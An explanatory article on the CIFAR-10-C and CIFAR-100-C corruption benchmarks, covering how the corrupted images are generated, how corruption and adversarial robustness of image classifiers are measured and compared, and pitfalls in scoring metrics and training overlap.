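# CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C: corruption robustness and its trade-off with L2 and L-infinity adversarial robustness

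## Two tests of an image classifier: ordinary damage and deliberate attack

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are sets of damaged pictures for testing image classifiers. They were made by running a program that adds noise, blur, fog, compression or some other everyday fault to the test images of two older datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on these pictures measures a classifier's corruption robustness. In a harsher test, researchers give each picture a small change, often too small for a person to notice, computed to make that particular classifier fail. Accuracy on these altered pictures measures adversarial robustness.

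The two scores can differ widely. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained a network in the ordinary way. It correctly classified 95.1% of the undamaged CIFAR-10 test images and 74.6% of the damaged ones. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, another network with ordinary training correctly classifies 94.78% of the undamaged images and 0.0% under attack. Researchers disagree about how training that raises one score affects the other. Kireev and colleagues found no consensus even on whether training against attacks helps with ordinary damage.

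### The images and the classifier

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from a larger collection called 80 million tiny images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000, with 1,000 test images per class. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 classes, each with 500 training and 100 test images. Its classes are also finer, with separate ones for maple, oak, palm, pine and willow.

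Each pixel has a red, green and blue value, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier f turns that list into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the classifier gives little probability to the correct label y of image x. Standard training uses clean images, varied only by random flips and crops. Clean accuracy is the share of the 10,000 clean test images that the classifier gets right.

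### Average case and worst case

The benchmark's usual definitions come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Let D be the distribution of images and labels, and let C be a set of corruptions, each a function c that turns an image into a damaged image. Then

corruption robustness = E over c in C of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ].

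Corruption robustness is the share of images a classifier still gets right, averaged over corruptions. In principle, each corruption is weighted by how often it occurs in the world, but nobody knows those frequencies, and the usual score gives equal weight to 15 corruption types at five severities. The choice of corruption c does not depend on the classifier f, so every classifier is tested on the same corrupted images.

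For adversarial robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich write

min over ‖δ‖ₚ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y ),

where δ is a change added to the image and b is a small budget for its size. Read literally, this formula has a single δ that serves for all images at once, because the minimum stands outside the probability. That is not the quantity researchers normally report. They let the attacker choose a new δ for every image, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, make explicit. They define the error set as all the points in image space that the classifier gets wrong, and adversarial robustness as the probability that an image lies farther than ε from that set. Equivalently,

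adversarial robustness = P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε ).

Corruption accuracy is averaged over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, so a picture that the classifier gets wrong under 10 of them still counts as 65/75 correct. Adversarial accuracy counts a picture as wrong if the classifier misclassifies any version of it within the allowed region.

If every corruption moved an image by less than ε, the adversarial definition would already cover every corrupted image, so average accuracy under corruption would be at least as high as worst-case accuracy under attack. Whether this guarantee applies to CIFAR-10-C depends on how large its corruptions are.

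### Two ways to measure the size of a change

The L2 norm of a change is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the 3,072 squared differences. The L-infinity norm is the largest single difference. The usual limits, or perturbation radii, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are ε = 0.5 in L2 and ε = 8/255, about 0.031, in L-infinity. The *RobustBench* leaderboard paper (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) takes these values from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the allowed region.

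These limits permit different kinds of change. Under the L-infinity limit, an attacker may shift all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8/255. The largest such change has an L2 length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5. Under the L2 limit, an attacker may move a single value by 0.5, which is half of its full range and about 16 times what the L-infinity limit allows. The attacker may instead shift about 254 values by 8/255 each, or all of them by about 2.3/255. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids, so a figure for adversarial robustness is hard to interpret without its norm and radius.

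### Finding the worst change, and training against it

No one can check every point in the allowed region, and for neural networks the exact calculation is intractable. Researchers search instead. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

δ ← Π[ δ + α · g ].

Here g is the direction that raises the loss fastest and α is the step size. For L-infinity attacks, g is the sign of the loss gradient with respect to the image, so every value moves by the same amount. For L2 attacks, g is the gradient scaled to length 1. If a step leaves the allowed region, the projection Π brings δ back by clipping each value to between −ε and ε for L-infinity, or by shrinking δ to length ε for L2. It also keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The search starts from zero or from a random point in the region.

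Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this search part of training. Their objective is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

For each batch of images, PGD approximates the inner maximum by finding changes that raise the current model's loss. An ordinary training step then works toward the outer minimum by lowering the loss on the changed images. On CIFAR-10 the group used seven PGD steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. Danskin's theorem justifies training on the worst points when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

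The adversarially trained network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, against 95.2% for the same architecture with standard training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. These three figures are upper bounds on its true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss a harmful change that exists.

A bound of this kind can be badly wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to its usual loss, the cross-entropy. When a classifier gives nearly all its probability to the correct class, the gradient of that loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the search has no direction to follow. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence with fixed settings:

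- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same search on a loss built from ratios of score differences, which does not vanish when the classifier is very confident, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

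An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein applied this test to 49 published models and got lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. In one of the worst failures of a single attack, a defence by Pang and colleagues had 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy search but 0.00% against the search on the other loss. The network of Mądry and colleagues held up much better, and RobustBench lists it at 44.04% accuracy under attack. As of April 2026, the top entry on the leaderboard has 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on clean images.

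AutoAttack searches for adversarial examples and can miss some, so it can overestimate a model's robustness. Croce and colleagues describe a model whose accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack but fell to 7.40% when they restarted Square Attack 30 times. The leaderboard now shows a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, because an attack that doesn't use gradients should not succeed where those attacks failed. Anyone can measure corruption accuracy exactly by running the classifier on the fixed files and counting the correct answers. When a paper reports that a method improves both kinds of robustness, the adversarial result therefore needs checking more often than the corruption result.

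### Corruptions are larger than attacks, but not aimed

If each of an image's 3,072 values receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, the change typically has an L2 norm of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.54. That is about eleven times the L2 attack limit and more than three times the largest L2 norm that the L-infinity limit permits.

Kireev and colleagues measured the average L2 distance between clean and corrupted images for all 15 types in CIFAR-10-C. A selection:

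| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 1.61 | 2.98 |
| JPEG compression | 1.59 | 2.07 | 2.38 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.19 | 4.31 | 5.34 |
| Contrast | 2.80 | 6.71 | 9.51 |
| Fog | 2.81 | 7.18 | 10.20 |
| Brightness | 2.26 | 6.85 | 12.95 |
| Elastic transform | 7.37 | 6.11 | 4.76 |

Of the 75 averages, only the mildest defocus blur falls below 0.5. Six fall below 1.74, but even those changes may still fall outside the L-infinity region, because a blur can alter a few values near an edge by much more than 8/255. The guarantee that worst-case accuracy gives for smaller changes therefore covers almost none of CIFAR-10-C. If adversarial training helps with corruptions, it does so for some reason other than this guarantee.

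Size is also a poor guide to harm. The elastic transform, which stretches and squeezes parts of the picture, gets shorter in L2 as its severity rises. Fog and brightness changes are of similar length, yet Kireev and colleagues found that fog lowers accuracy far more. And an attack within 8/255 takes a standard network to zero, while corruptions several times as long leave it right about three times in four. The difference is direction. An attack puts its whole length where this classifier is most sensitive, whereas noise 5.54 long moves the image by only about 0.1 along any direction fixed in advance. (Ford and colleagues build on this geometry to argue that errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples have a common origin.)

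### Three claims under one name

The word "trade-off" covers at least three claims in this literature, and they need different evidence.

The mildest claim is that a gain on one test does not transfer to the other. For example, a method may raise corruption accuracy but leave adversarial robustness unchanged. Showing this requires scores on both tests for two models that have the same architecture and training data and differ only in the method. It also requires an estimate of how much the scores vary by chance. Kireev and colleagues repeated one of their training methods with three random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.2 points in corruption accuracy, so a gap of about that size could be due to chance. A lack of transfer may only mean that the method does nothing for the second problem, so it is not evidence that the two kinds of robustness conflict.

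A stronger claim is that a given method improves one kind of robustness but reduces the other. To support it, a study has to show that the second score falls and specify the settings at which this happens. In adversarial training, the experimenter chooses the radius, and a drop in corruption accuracy at 8/255 is not evidence of a drop at 1/255. The network of Mądry and colleagues also lost about eight points of clean accuracy, and a classifier that gets more clean pictures wrong will usually get more foggy ones wrong too. Its corruption accuracy could therefore fall because adversarial robustness conflicts with clean accuracy, without any separate conflict between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions. Studies that report clean accuracy alongside both robustness scores at least let readers see when clean accuracy has fallen too.

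A classifier that always gave the true label would pass both tests perfectly, provided that neither attacks nor corruptions change that label. Attack radii are meant to be small enough to leave it unchanged, and work on corruptions normally assumes that the damage does too. The strongest claim, that no classifier can do well on both tests, therefore doesn't follow from the definitions. Repeated failures can't prove it either, because a later model might succeed. An argument for it has to rest on something else, such as too little training data, too small a network or a limit on what training can find. Such limits can change. For example, Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks trained against PGD learned nothing and gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Larger networks learned to resist the same attack.

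## How the corrupted images are made

The CIFAR benchmarks are smaller versions of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in a 2018 draft, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*. They made ImageNet-C by corrupting photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much larger pictures than CIFAR. The draft also included a dataset of icons for testing whether classifiers recognise familiar objects in new styles. The 2019 paper that superseded it kept the same 15 types of corruption, replaced the icons with a test of how steady a classifier's predictions are, and came with smaller versions of the benchmark, including CIFAR-10-C.

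Hendrycks and Dietterich's main finding, on ImageNet, was that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet (2012) and ResNet-50 (2015), so clean accuracy could not stand in for it. The error on clean photographs fell from 43.5% to 23.9%. Errors on corrupted photographs fell too, but mostly because ResNet-50 made fewer errors on everything. The extra errors caused by corruption hardly changed. Averaged over the 15 corruption types, ResNet-50's were 105% of AlexNet's.

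In their 2018 draft, Hendrycks and Dietterich report that when they applied the corruptions to 32 by 32 images, which is CIFAR's image size, the results did not predict robustness on larger images. A result on CIFAR-10-C may therefore not carry over to photographs of ordinary size.

### Nineteen types at five severities

The program takes a test image, applies one corruption function at one of five severities, and saves the result with the original label. It repeats this for every combination of image, corruption type and severity. It never combines corruptions, such as fog and noise, in the same image.

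| Family | Main types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transform, pixelate, JPEG compression | Saturate |

CIFAR-10-C contains 95 corrupted versions of each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, one for each combination of 19 corruption types and five severities. This gives 950,000 images, of which 750,000 come from the 15 main types. Averaging over corruptions does not enlarge the sample of objects on which the classifier is tested, because every version comes from the same 10,000 photographs.

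The usual score is an average over the 15 main corruption types, but some papers use a different set. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in neural networks, uses all 19. Ford and colleagues use 15, but with speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost. Averages over different sets are not strictly comparable, even for the same network.

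### The algorithms

The CIFAR settings below come from YAMLE, a software library that adapts the original code and rewrites a few parts of it, mainly the motion blur.

Gaussian noise imitates a photograph taken in poor light. The program adds a separate random number to each of the 3,072 values, with a standard deviation that rises from 0.04 at severity 1 to 0.10 at severity 5, and clips the results to between 0 and 1. Shot noise imitates the graininess of light, which arrives in discrete photons. The program multiplies a value x by a constant c, draws a whole number from the Poisson distribution with mean cx, and divides it by c. The standard deviation is √(x/c), so bright values get more noise than dark ones, and c falls from 500 to 50 as the severity rises. For speckle noise, which also grows with brightness, the program adds x times a Gaussian random number whose standard deviation rises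 from 0.06 to 0.2. At severity 5, each of these three methods adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to a mid-grey value of 0.5. Impulse noise imitates bit errors by setting a few values to 0 or 1. At severity 5 it replaces 7% of them, or about 215 of the 3,072.

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. For defocus blur, the weights form a disc. On CIFAR, the disc's radius is at most half a pixel at severities 1 to 3, so it contains only the central pixel, and all the blurring comes from a slight softening of the disc's edge. At severity 1, each pixel keeps about 84% of its own value, which is why defocus blur was the only corruption in the earlier table to fall below the L2 attack limit of 0.5. At severity 5, the radius is 1.5, so the disc covers a 3 by 3 block and each pixel becomes the average of the nine pixels in that block.

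Motion blur averages pixels along a line at a random angle. Zoom blur averages the image with enlarged copies of itself, up to about 25% larger at severity 5. Frosted-glass blur applies a light Gaussian blur, swaps pixels with random neighbours, then applies another light Gaussian blur. It uses one round of swaps at severities 1 to 3 and two rounds at severities 4 and 5.

Fog takes more steps. The program first makes a random cloud with the diamond-square algorithm:

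1. Start with a coarse grid of points.
2. Give each point midway between known points their average plus a random bump.
3. Halve the spacing of the grid, make the bumps smaller, and repeat until every pixel has a value.
4. Rescale the result so that it runs from 0 to 1.

Call this cloud F. If the brightest value in the picture x is 1, the foggy picture is

(x + tF) / (1 + t),

where t rises from 0.2 to 1.5. At severity 5 this is 0.4x + 0.6F, so the original keeps 40% of its contrast and a random cloud lies on top of it. The bumps also shrink more slowly at high severity, by a factor of 1.75 at each halving instead of 3, so the cloud has more fine detail. The other weather types are simpler to describe. Brightness adds between 0.05 and 0.3 to the picture's brightness while keeping its hue. Frost blends in a random piece of one of five stored pictures of frost. Snow scatters random flakes,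 smears them at a random angle and whitens the picture slightly.

Among the digital types, contrast reduction is a single formula. If m is the average of a colour channel over the whole picture, each value x in that channel becomes

m + k(x − m),

where k falls from 0.75 to 0.15. Pixelation shrinks the picture to 30 by 30 pixels at severity 1, or 20 by 20 at severity 5, and enlarges it again. JPEG compression saves the picture at a quality setting between 80 and 40 and reopens it.

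The elastic transform changes an image less in L2 distance as its severity rises, because the higher settings move the whole picture less and distort it more locally. The transform first shifts and skews the whole picture by moving three anchor points at random, then gives each pixel a small displacement. At severity 1, the anchor points move by up to 2.56 pixels in each direction and there is no local displacement. At severity 5, they move by at most 0.96 pixels, but each pixel also moves by about half a pixel, in a direction that changes over a distance of a pixel or two. Local displacement bends the object's outline but changes fewer pixel values than shifting the whole picture, which leaves the object intact.

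For two of the extra types, the severity level changes the kind of effect, not only its strength. Saturate reduces colour saturation at severities 1 and 2 and increases it at 3 to 5. Spatter adds water drops to the image at severities 1 to 3 and mud at 4 and 5.

These settings come from an adaptation, so they need checking against the released images. Kireev and colleagues' measured distances make this possible for contrast and Gaussian noise. At severities 1, 3 and 5, the contrast settings remove 25%, 60% and 85% of each pixel value's distance from the average, so the lengths of the changes should be in the ratio 1 : 2.4 : 3.4. The measured lengths match this ratio almost exactly. For Gaussian noise, the measured lengths are 1% to 4% shorter than the settings imply, which is consistent with clipping.

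### Two pixels under noise and under low contrast

Suppose two neighbouring pixels have red values of 0.60 and 0.40, in a picture whose average red value is 0.50. Their red values are 51 steps apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

For Gaussian noise at severity 5, the program draws a separate number for each pixel from the standard normal distribution, multiplies it by 0.10, and adds the result to the pixel's value. If two pixels start at 0.60 and 0.40 and their draws are −1.2 and +0.9, they become 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48 and 0.40 + 0.09 = 0.49, so the darker pixel is now the brighter one. The noise in the difference between two pixels has a standard deviation of 0.10 × √2, or about 0.14, so a gap of 0.20 reverses about 8% of the time. At severity 1, the same gap would almost never reverse.

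Contrast reduction at severity 5 is deterministic. The first pixel becomes 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.515 and the second 0.50 − 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.485. The gap shrinks from 51 steps to fewer than 8, but the brighter pixel stays brighter. Anyone who knew the average and the factor could recover the picture, except for the detail lost to rounding when 256 levels are fitted into about 39. This doesn't work for noise, because the noisy picture alone doesn't reveal the random draws.

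File sizes show the same difference between the two corruptions. Ten thousand CIFAR images take up 29.3 MiB without compression. In the copy distributed by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, the images with severity-5 contrast reduction take up 12.56 MiB, and those with severity-5 Gaussian noise take up 28.34 MiB. Noise barely compresses, while reducing contrast leaves less detail to store.

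### How CIFAR severities differ from ImageNet-C severities

The two benchmarks use the same functions with different numbers. These are the settings in YAMLE for eight of the main types, from severity 1 to severity 5:

| Corruption | Quantity | CIFAR | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
| Impulse noise | Share of values replaced | 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 7% | 3%, 6%, 9%, 17%, 27% |
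| Defocus blur | Radius in pixels | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Fog | Strength t | 0.2, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 | 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3 |
| Brightness | Amount added | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Contrast | Factor k | 0.75, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |
| Pixelate | Width kept | 95%, 90%, 85%, 75%, 65% | 60%, 50%, 40%, 30%, 25% |
| JPEG compression | Quality | 80, 65, 58, 50, 40 | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 |

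For defocus blur, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression, even the mildest ImageNet-C setting is at least as strong as the harshest CIFAR one. "Severity 3" therefore describes different amounts of damage in the two benchmarks. Part of the gap comes from picture size. An ImageNet classifier typically receives 224 by 224 pixels, 49 times as many as a CIFAR classifier. The severity-5 defocus disc covers 317 pixels on ImageNet and 9 on CIFAR, a little under 1% of the picture in both cases. Weaker noise also makes sense on CIFAR, because a network has fewer neighbouring pixels over which to average it out. But picture size doesn't justify weaker brightness or contrast changes, which affect every pixel in the same way at any resolution.

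The steps between severities are also uneven. Gaussian noise on CIFAR rises by half from severity 1 to 2 but by only a ninth from 4 to 5. Averaged over all corruption types, accuracy falls steadily. In *PRIME* (2021), a paper on data augmentation, a ResNet-18 with standard training gets 95.0% on clean images and 87.4%, 81.7%, 75.7%, 68.3% and 56.7% at severities 1 to 5 of CIFAR-10-C. But accuracy on a single type can fall much less evenly. The standard network that Ford and colleagues tested scored 94.90% on fog at severity 1 and 91.69% at severity 4, then dropped to 76.58% at severity 5.

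### Random draws and the released files

Nine of the 15 main types use random numbers: the three noises, frosted-glass blur, motion blur, snow, frost, fog and the elastic transform. So do two of the extra types, speckle noise and spatter. Each image gets its own draw, so the fog pattern, for example, differs between images. Hendrycks and Dietterich added this variation because real corruptions also vary at a given strength. Defocus blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and the extra types Gaussian blur and saturate have no random part.

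Anyone who runs the program again will therefore get different pictures for most types unless they fix the random numbers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*, instead released one finished set of CIFAR-10-C images on 9 January 2019. The images are stored as .npy files, the format the Python library NumPy uses to save arrays of numbers. Each corruption type has one file of 50,000 images. The first 10,000 are the test images at severity 1, the next 10,000 the same images at severity 2, and so on up to severity 5. Counting from zero, test image i at severity s is at position 10,000 × (s − 1) + i. A single file, labels.npy, holds the labels for all the types. CIFAR-100-C is a separate download with the same layout, as the loading code in TorchUncertainty, another software library, shows. That code also stores a checksum for every file, so users can confirm they have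 the same images as everyone else.

ImageNet-C's own instructions, reprinted in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, strongly favour the stored images over corruptions computed in memory during the test, because stored images make the evaluation deterministic and consistent. TensorFlow's program for regenerating ImageNet-C fixes the random numbers, but two programs that do this can still produce different images if their code differs. For example, YAMLE replaced the original motion blur to avoid depending on another library, and its snow also uses the new blur. Ford and colleagues could not compute motion blur, snow or frost in memory on ImageNet because they had trouble installing the required software.

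### The JPEG artefact in ImageNet-C

Storing corrupted images as compressed files can damage them further. ImageNet-C consists of lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage, as Hendrycks and Dietterich point out. Ford and colleagues found that this barely visible change can greatly reduce accuracy. They trained an InceptionV3 network on images with Gaussian noise and tested it on severity-5 Gaussian noise. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory and 10% accurate on the released files. In one example, the network correctly classified a noisy image of a space shuttle with 99% confidence, but classified it as a submarine after compression.

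The artefact also distorts comparisons between methods. Training on noise appears to have less effect, good or bad, on the released JPEG files than on the images in memory. Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, it raised accuracy by 27.2 points in memory (from 40.3% to 67.5%) but by only 3.7 points on the files (from 36.6% to 40.3%). A likely reason is that the network had learned to cope with noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, and compression changes that pattern. On severity-5 fog, noise training lowered accuracy by 11.4 points in memory but by only 2.5 points on the files.

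*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) counts the in-memory and on-disk versions of most corruptions separately, for a total of 38 types.

CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem. Ford and colleagues note that saving the images as .npy files added no further noise. The file size is consistent with this, since 950,000 images of 3,072 one-byte values take up 2.92 GB uncompressed and the released archive is 2.9 GB, so lossy compression did not shrink it. CIFAR-100-C uses the same array format. Both sets round every value to one of 256 levels, but this changes each value by less than 1/255. Only the file for the JPEG corruption contains JPEG damage. Researchers can therefore use the stored CIFAR images for consistency without losing accuracy.

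### The rule against training on the test corruptions

The benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions that were not in its training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich compare this with how easily people recognise objects through a new Instagram filter. If a network were trained on the test corruptions, its score would overstate its robustness to other corruptions. Earlier studies they cite found that fine-tuning a network on one type of blur does not necessarily make it robust to others.

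The 2018 draft said that networks should not be trained on any of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. The 2019 paper only discourages such training and asks researchers to state clearly whether they did it. It still allows cropping, mirroring and other distortions, such as uniform noise. Researchers can use the four extra corruption types, one from each family, to choose settings during development, so they don't need to tune a method on the test itself.

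The separation between tuning and test corruptions is weaker than it looks. Speckle noise at severity 5 is as strong on a mid-grey pixel as Gaussian noise and shot noise, and all three disturb each value independently. Tuning a method on speckle noise therefore in effect tunes it for Gaussian and shot noise, which are two of the 15 test types. Allowing uniform noise for tuning causes the same problem, because uniform noise with the same spread as Gaussian noise differs from it only in the shape of its distribution.

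Researchers who train on Gaussian noise have handled the overlap in different ways. Ford and colleagues exclude Gaussian noise from their average but keep shot, impulse and speckle noise, so their noise-trained networks are still scored on corruptions similar to those in the training data. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) is stricter, reporting one score on all of ImageNet-C and another without any of the noise types. It finds that noise training also helps with the remaining blur, weather and digital corruptions if the noise strength is well chosen.

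## How the scores are computed and what they show

Every score on CIFAR-10-C comes from 75 error rates, one for each of the 15 main corruption types at each of the five severities. Let E_f(c, s) be the share of the 10,000 test images that a classifier f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. Then

corruption accuracy = 1 − (1/75) Σ_c Σ_s E_f(c, s).

This average treats all corruption types alike, although some are much harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to allow for that, since fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. For ImageNet-C they divide the classifier's errors on each type by those of a baseline network b, and average the 15 ratios:

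mCE = (1/15) Σ_c [ Σ_s E_f(c, s) / Σ_s E_b(c, s) ].

Their baseline is AlexNet. Researchers usually give the result as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. For a third score, relative mCE, they first subtract each network's error on clean images:

relative mCE = (1/15) Σ_c [ Σ_s (E_f(c, s) − E_f(clean)) / Σ_s (E_b(c, s) − E_b(clean)) ].

The 105% figure for ResNet-50 in the previous section was a relative mCE, which measures how many errors corruption adds, regardless of how many the classifier makes on clean images. An inaccurate classifier can therefore score well. One that answers "cat" for every picture gets 90% of the clean CIFAR-10 images wrong and 90% of every corrupted version, so corruption adds no errors and its relative mCE is a perfect 0, even though its corruption accuracy is 10%.

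Papers on CIFAR mostly report the plain average. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019), for example, reports unnormalised errors for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, and AlexNet-normalised errors for ImageNet-C. AlexNet's errors on ImageNet-C cannot serve as a baseline for a different set of images, and CIFAR-10-C has no standard baseline of its own. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that the plain average equals mCE when the baseline model gets everything wrong.

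Papers differ even in how they compute plain averages. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which studies networks that adjust themselves during the test, uses only severity 5, as earlier work on that subject did. Using only severity 5 would lower the score of the standard ResNet-18 in *PRIME* from 74.0% to 56.7%. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) averages over all the corruption types in most of its results, but uses only the 15 main ones to compare with RobustBench and other papers.

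### How the choice of score can reverse a verdict

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared Wide ResNets of the same architecture trained with standard training, Gaussian noise, adversarial training, or AutoAugment, a collection of image transformations that an automated search had selected for clean accuracy. They used the network with standard training as the baseline for mCE. They did not report relative mCE, but it can be calculated from their accuracies.

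| Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | mCE | Relative mCE | Worst type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3% | 77.3% | 100 | 100 | Impulse noise, 54.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 82.9% | 98 | 85 | Contrast, 57.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 81.0% | 108 | 44 | Impulse noise, 68.8% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 86.1% | 64 | 58 | Pixelate, 70.7% |

These averages cover the 15 types that Ford and colleagues used, not the usual 15, so they are not directly comparable with most others.

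Adversarial training raises corruption accuracy from 77.28% to 80.95%, but it also makes mCE worse, from 100 to 108. Three of the 15 types are enough to show why:

| Corruption | Standard error | Adversarial error | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.07% | 12.95% | +7.88 | 2.55 |
| Fog | 10.03% | 27.37% | +17.34 | 2.73 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 43.23% | 19.83% | −23.40 | 0.46 |

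The plain average depends on differences in error rate. The 23 points gained on frosted-glass blur offset nearly all of the 25 points lost on brightness and fog together, and gains on other corruption types give adversarial training the better average. In mCE, the improvement on frosted-glass blur lowers the sum of the ratios by only 0.54, while brightness and fog raise it by 3.28. A ratio can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit, and additional errors raise it most where the baseline makes few. Without brightness and fog, the adversarially trained network's mCE would be about 84.

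The result also depends on which network serves as the baseline. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", but if the adversarially trained network is the baseline, the standard network gets an mCE of about 120. Each network therefore looks worse than the other when the other is the baseline. This is less of a problem with AlexNet, the baseline for ImageNet-C, because it gets 43.5% of clean photographs wrong, so the score never involves dividing by an error rate as small as 5%.

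Most of the adversarially trained network's extra errors on brightened images have little to do with brightness, since its error rate is 9.0 points higher than the standard network's on clean images and 7.9 points higher on brightened ones. Relative mCE subtracts each network's clean error, which is why adversarial training gets such a good score, 44. But it also ranks adversarial training ahead of AutoAugment, although the AutoAugment network is more accurate on clean images and on ten of the 15 corruption types. Corruption accuracy is the clearest measure for comparing training methods. It needs no baseline, and reporting clean accuracy beside it shows how much of the difference between two networks was already there on clean images.

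A network can have a high average accuracy across corruptions and still do badly on one of them. The network trained on Gaussian noise has a higher corruption accuracy than the adversarially trained one, but it classifies only 57.0% of the low-contrast images correctly, compared with 82.3% for the standard network. Standard training would be better for someone whose camera often produces low-contrast pictures.

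### When training images resemble the test corruptions

A high score may also come from training images that look like the test images. Some of this overlap is explicit, since AutoAugment includes operations that change contrast and brightness. Yin and colleagues removed both before testing on CIFAR-10-C. *AugMix* removed the contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations, as well as Cutout, which blanks out part of a picture. "AutoAugment" can therefore refer to different training sets in different papers.

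Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that removing the exact test corruptions from training may not be enough. They trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each on one kind of transformation, and tested them on motion blur, which none of the training images had. But each training image combined several altered copies of a picture, and overlaid copies shifted by different amounts look much like a blur. Networks trained on geometric transformations, such as shifts, did much better on motion blur than the baseline, while those trained on colour changes did not.

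To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of a network with standard training. Let h(x) be the list of numbers in that layer for image x. They describe a transformation t by its average effect on the layer over 100 images:

φ(t) = average over x of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ].

They then sampled 100,000 transformations from a training method and took the distance from the corruption to the nearest of them:

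minimal sample distance = min over a of ‖ φ(a) − average of φ(c) ‖,

where a runs over the sampled transformations and the average covers 100 random draws of the corruption c.

The distance is measured to the nearest sample, rather than averaged over all samples, because of an experiment with mixed training data. Networks trained on impulse noise and motion blur in varying proportions kept a low error on impulse noise until almost none of their training images had it. A few similar examples seem to be enough for a network to learn from, so the average distance, which grows steadily as those examples become rarer, predicts error poorly.

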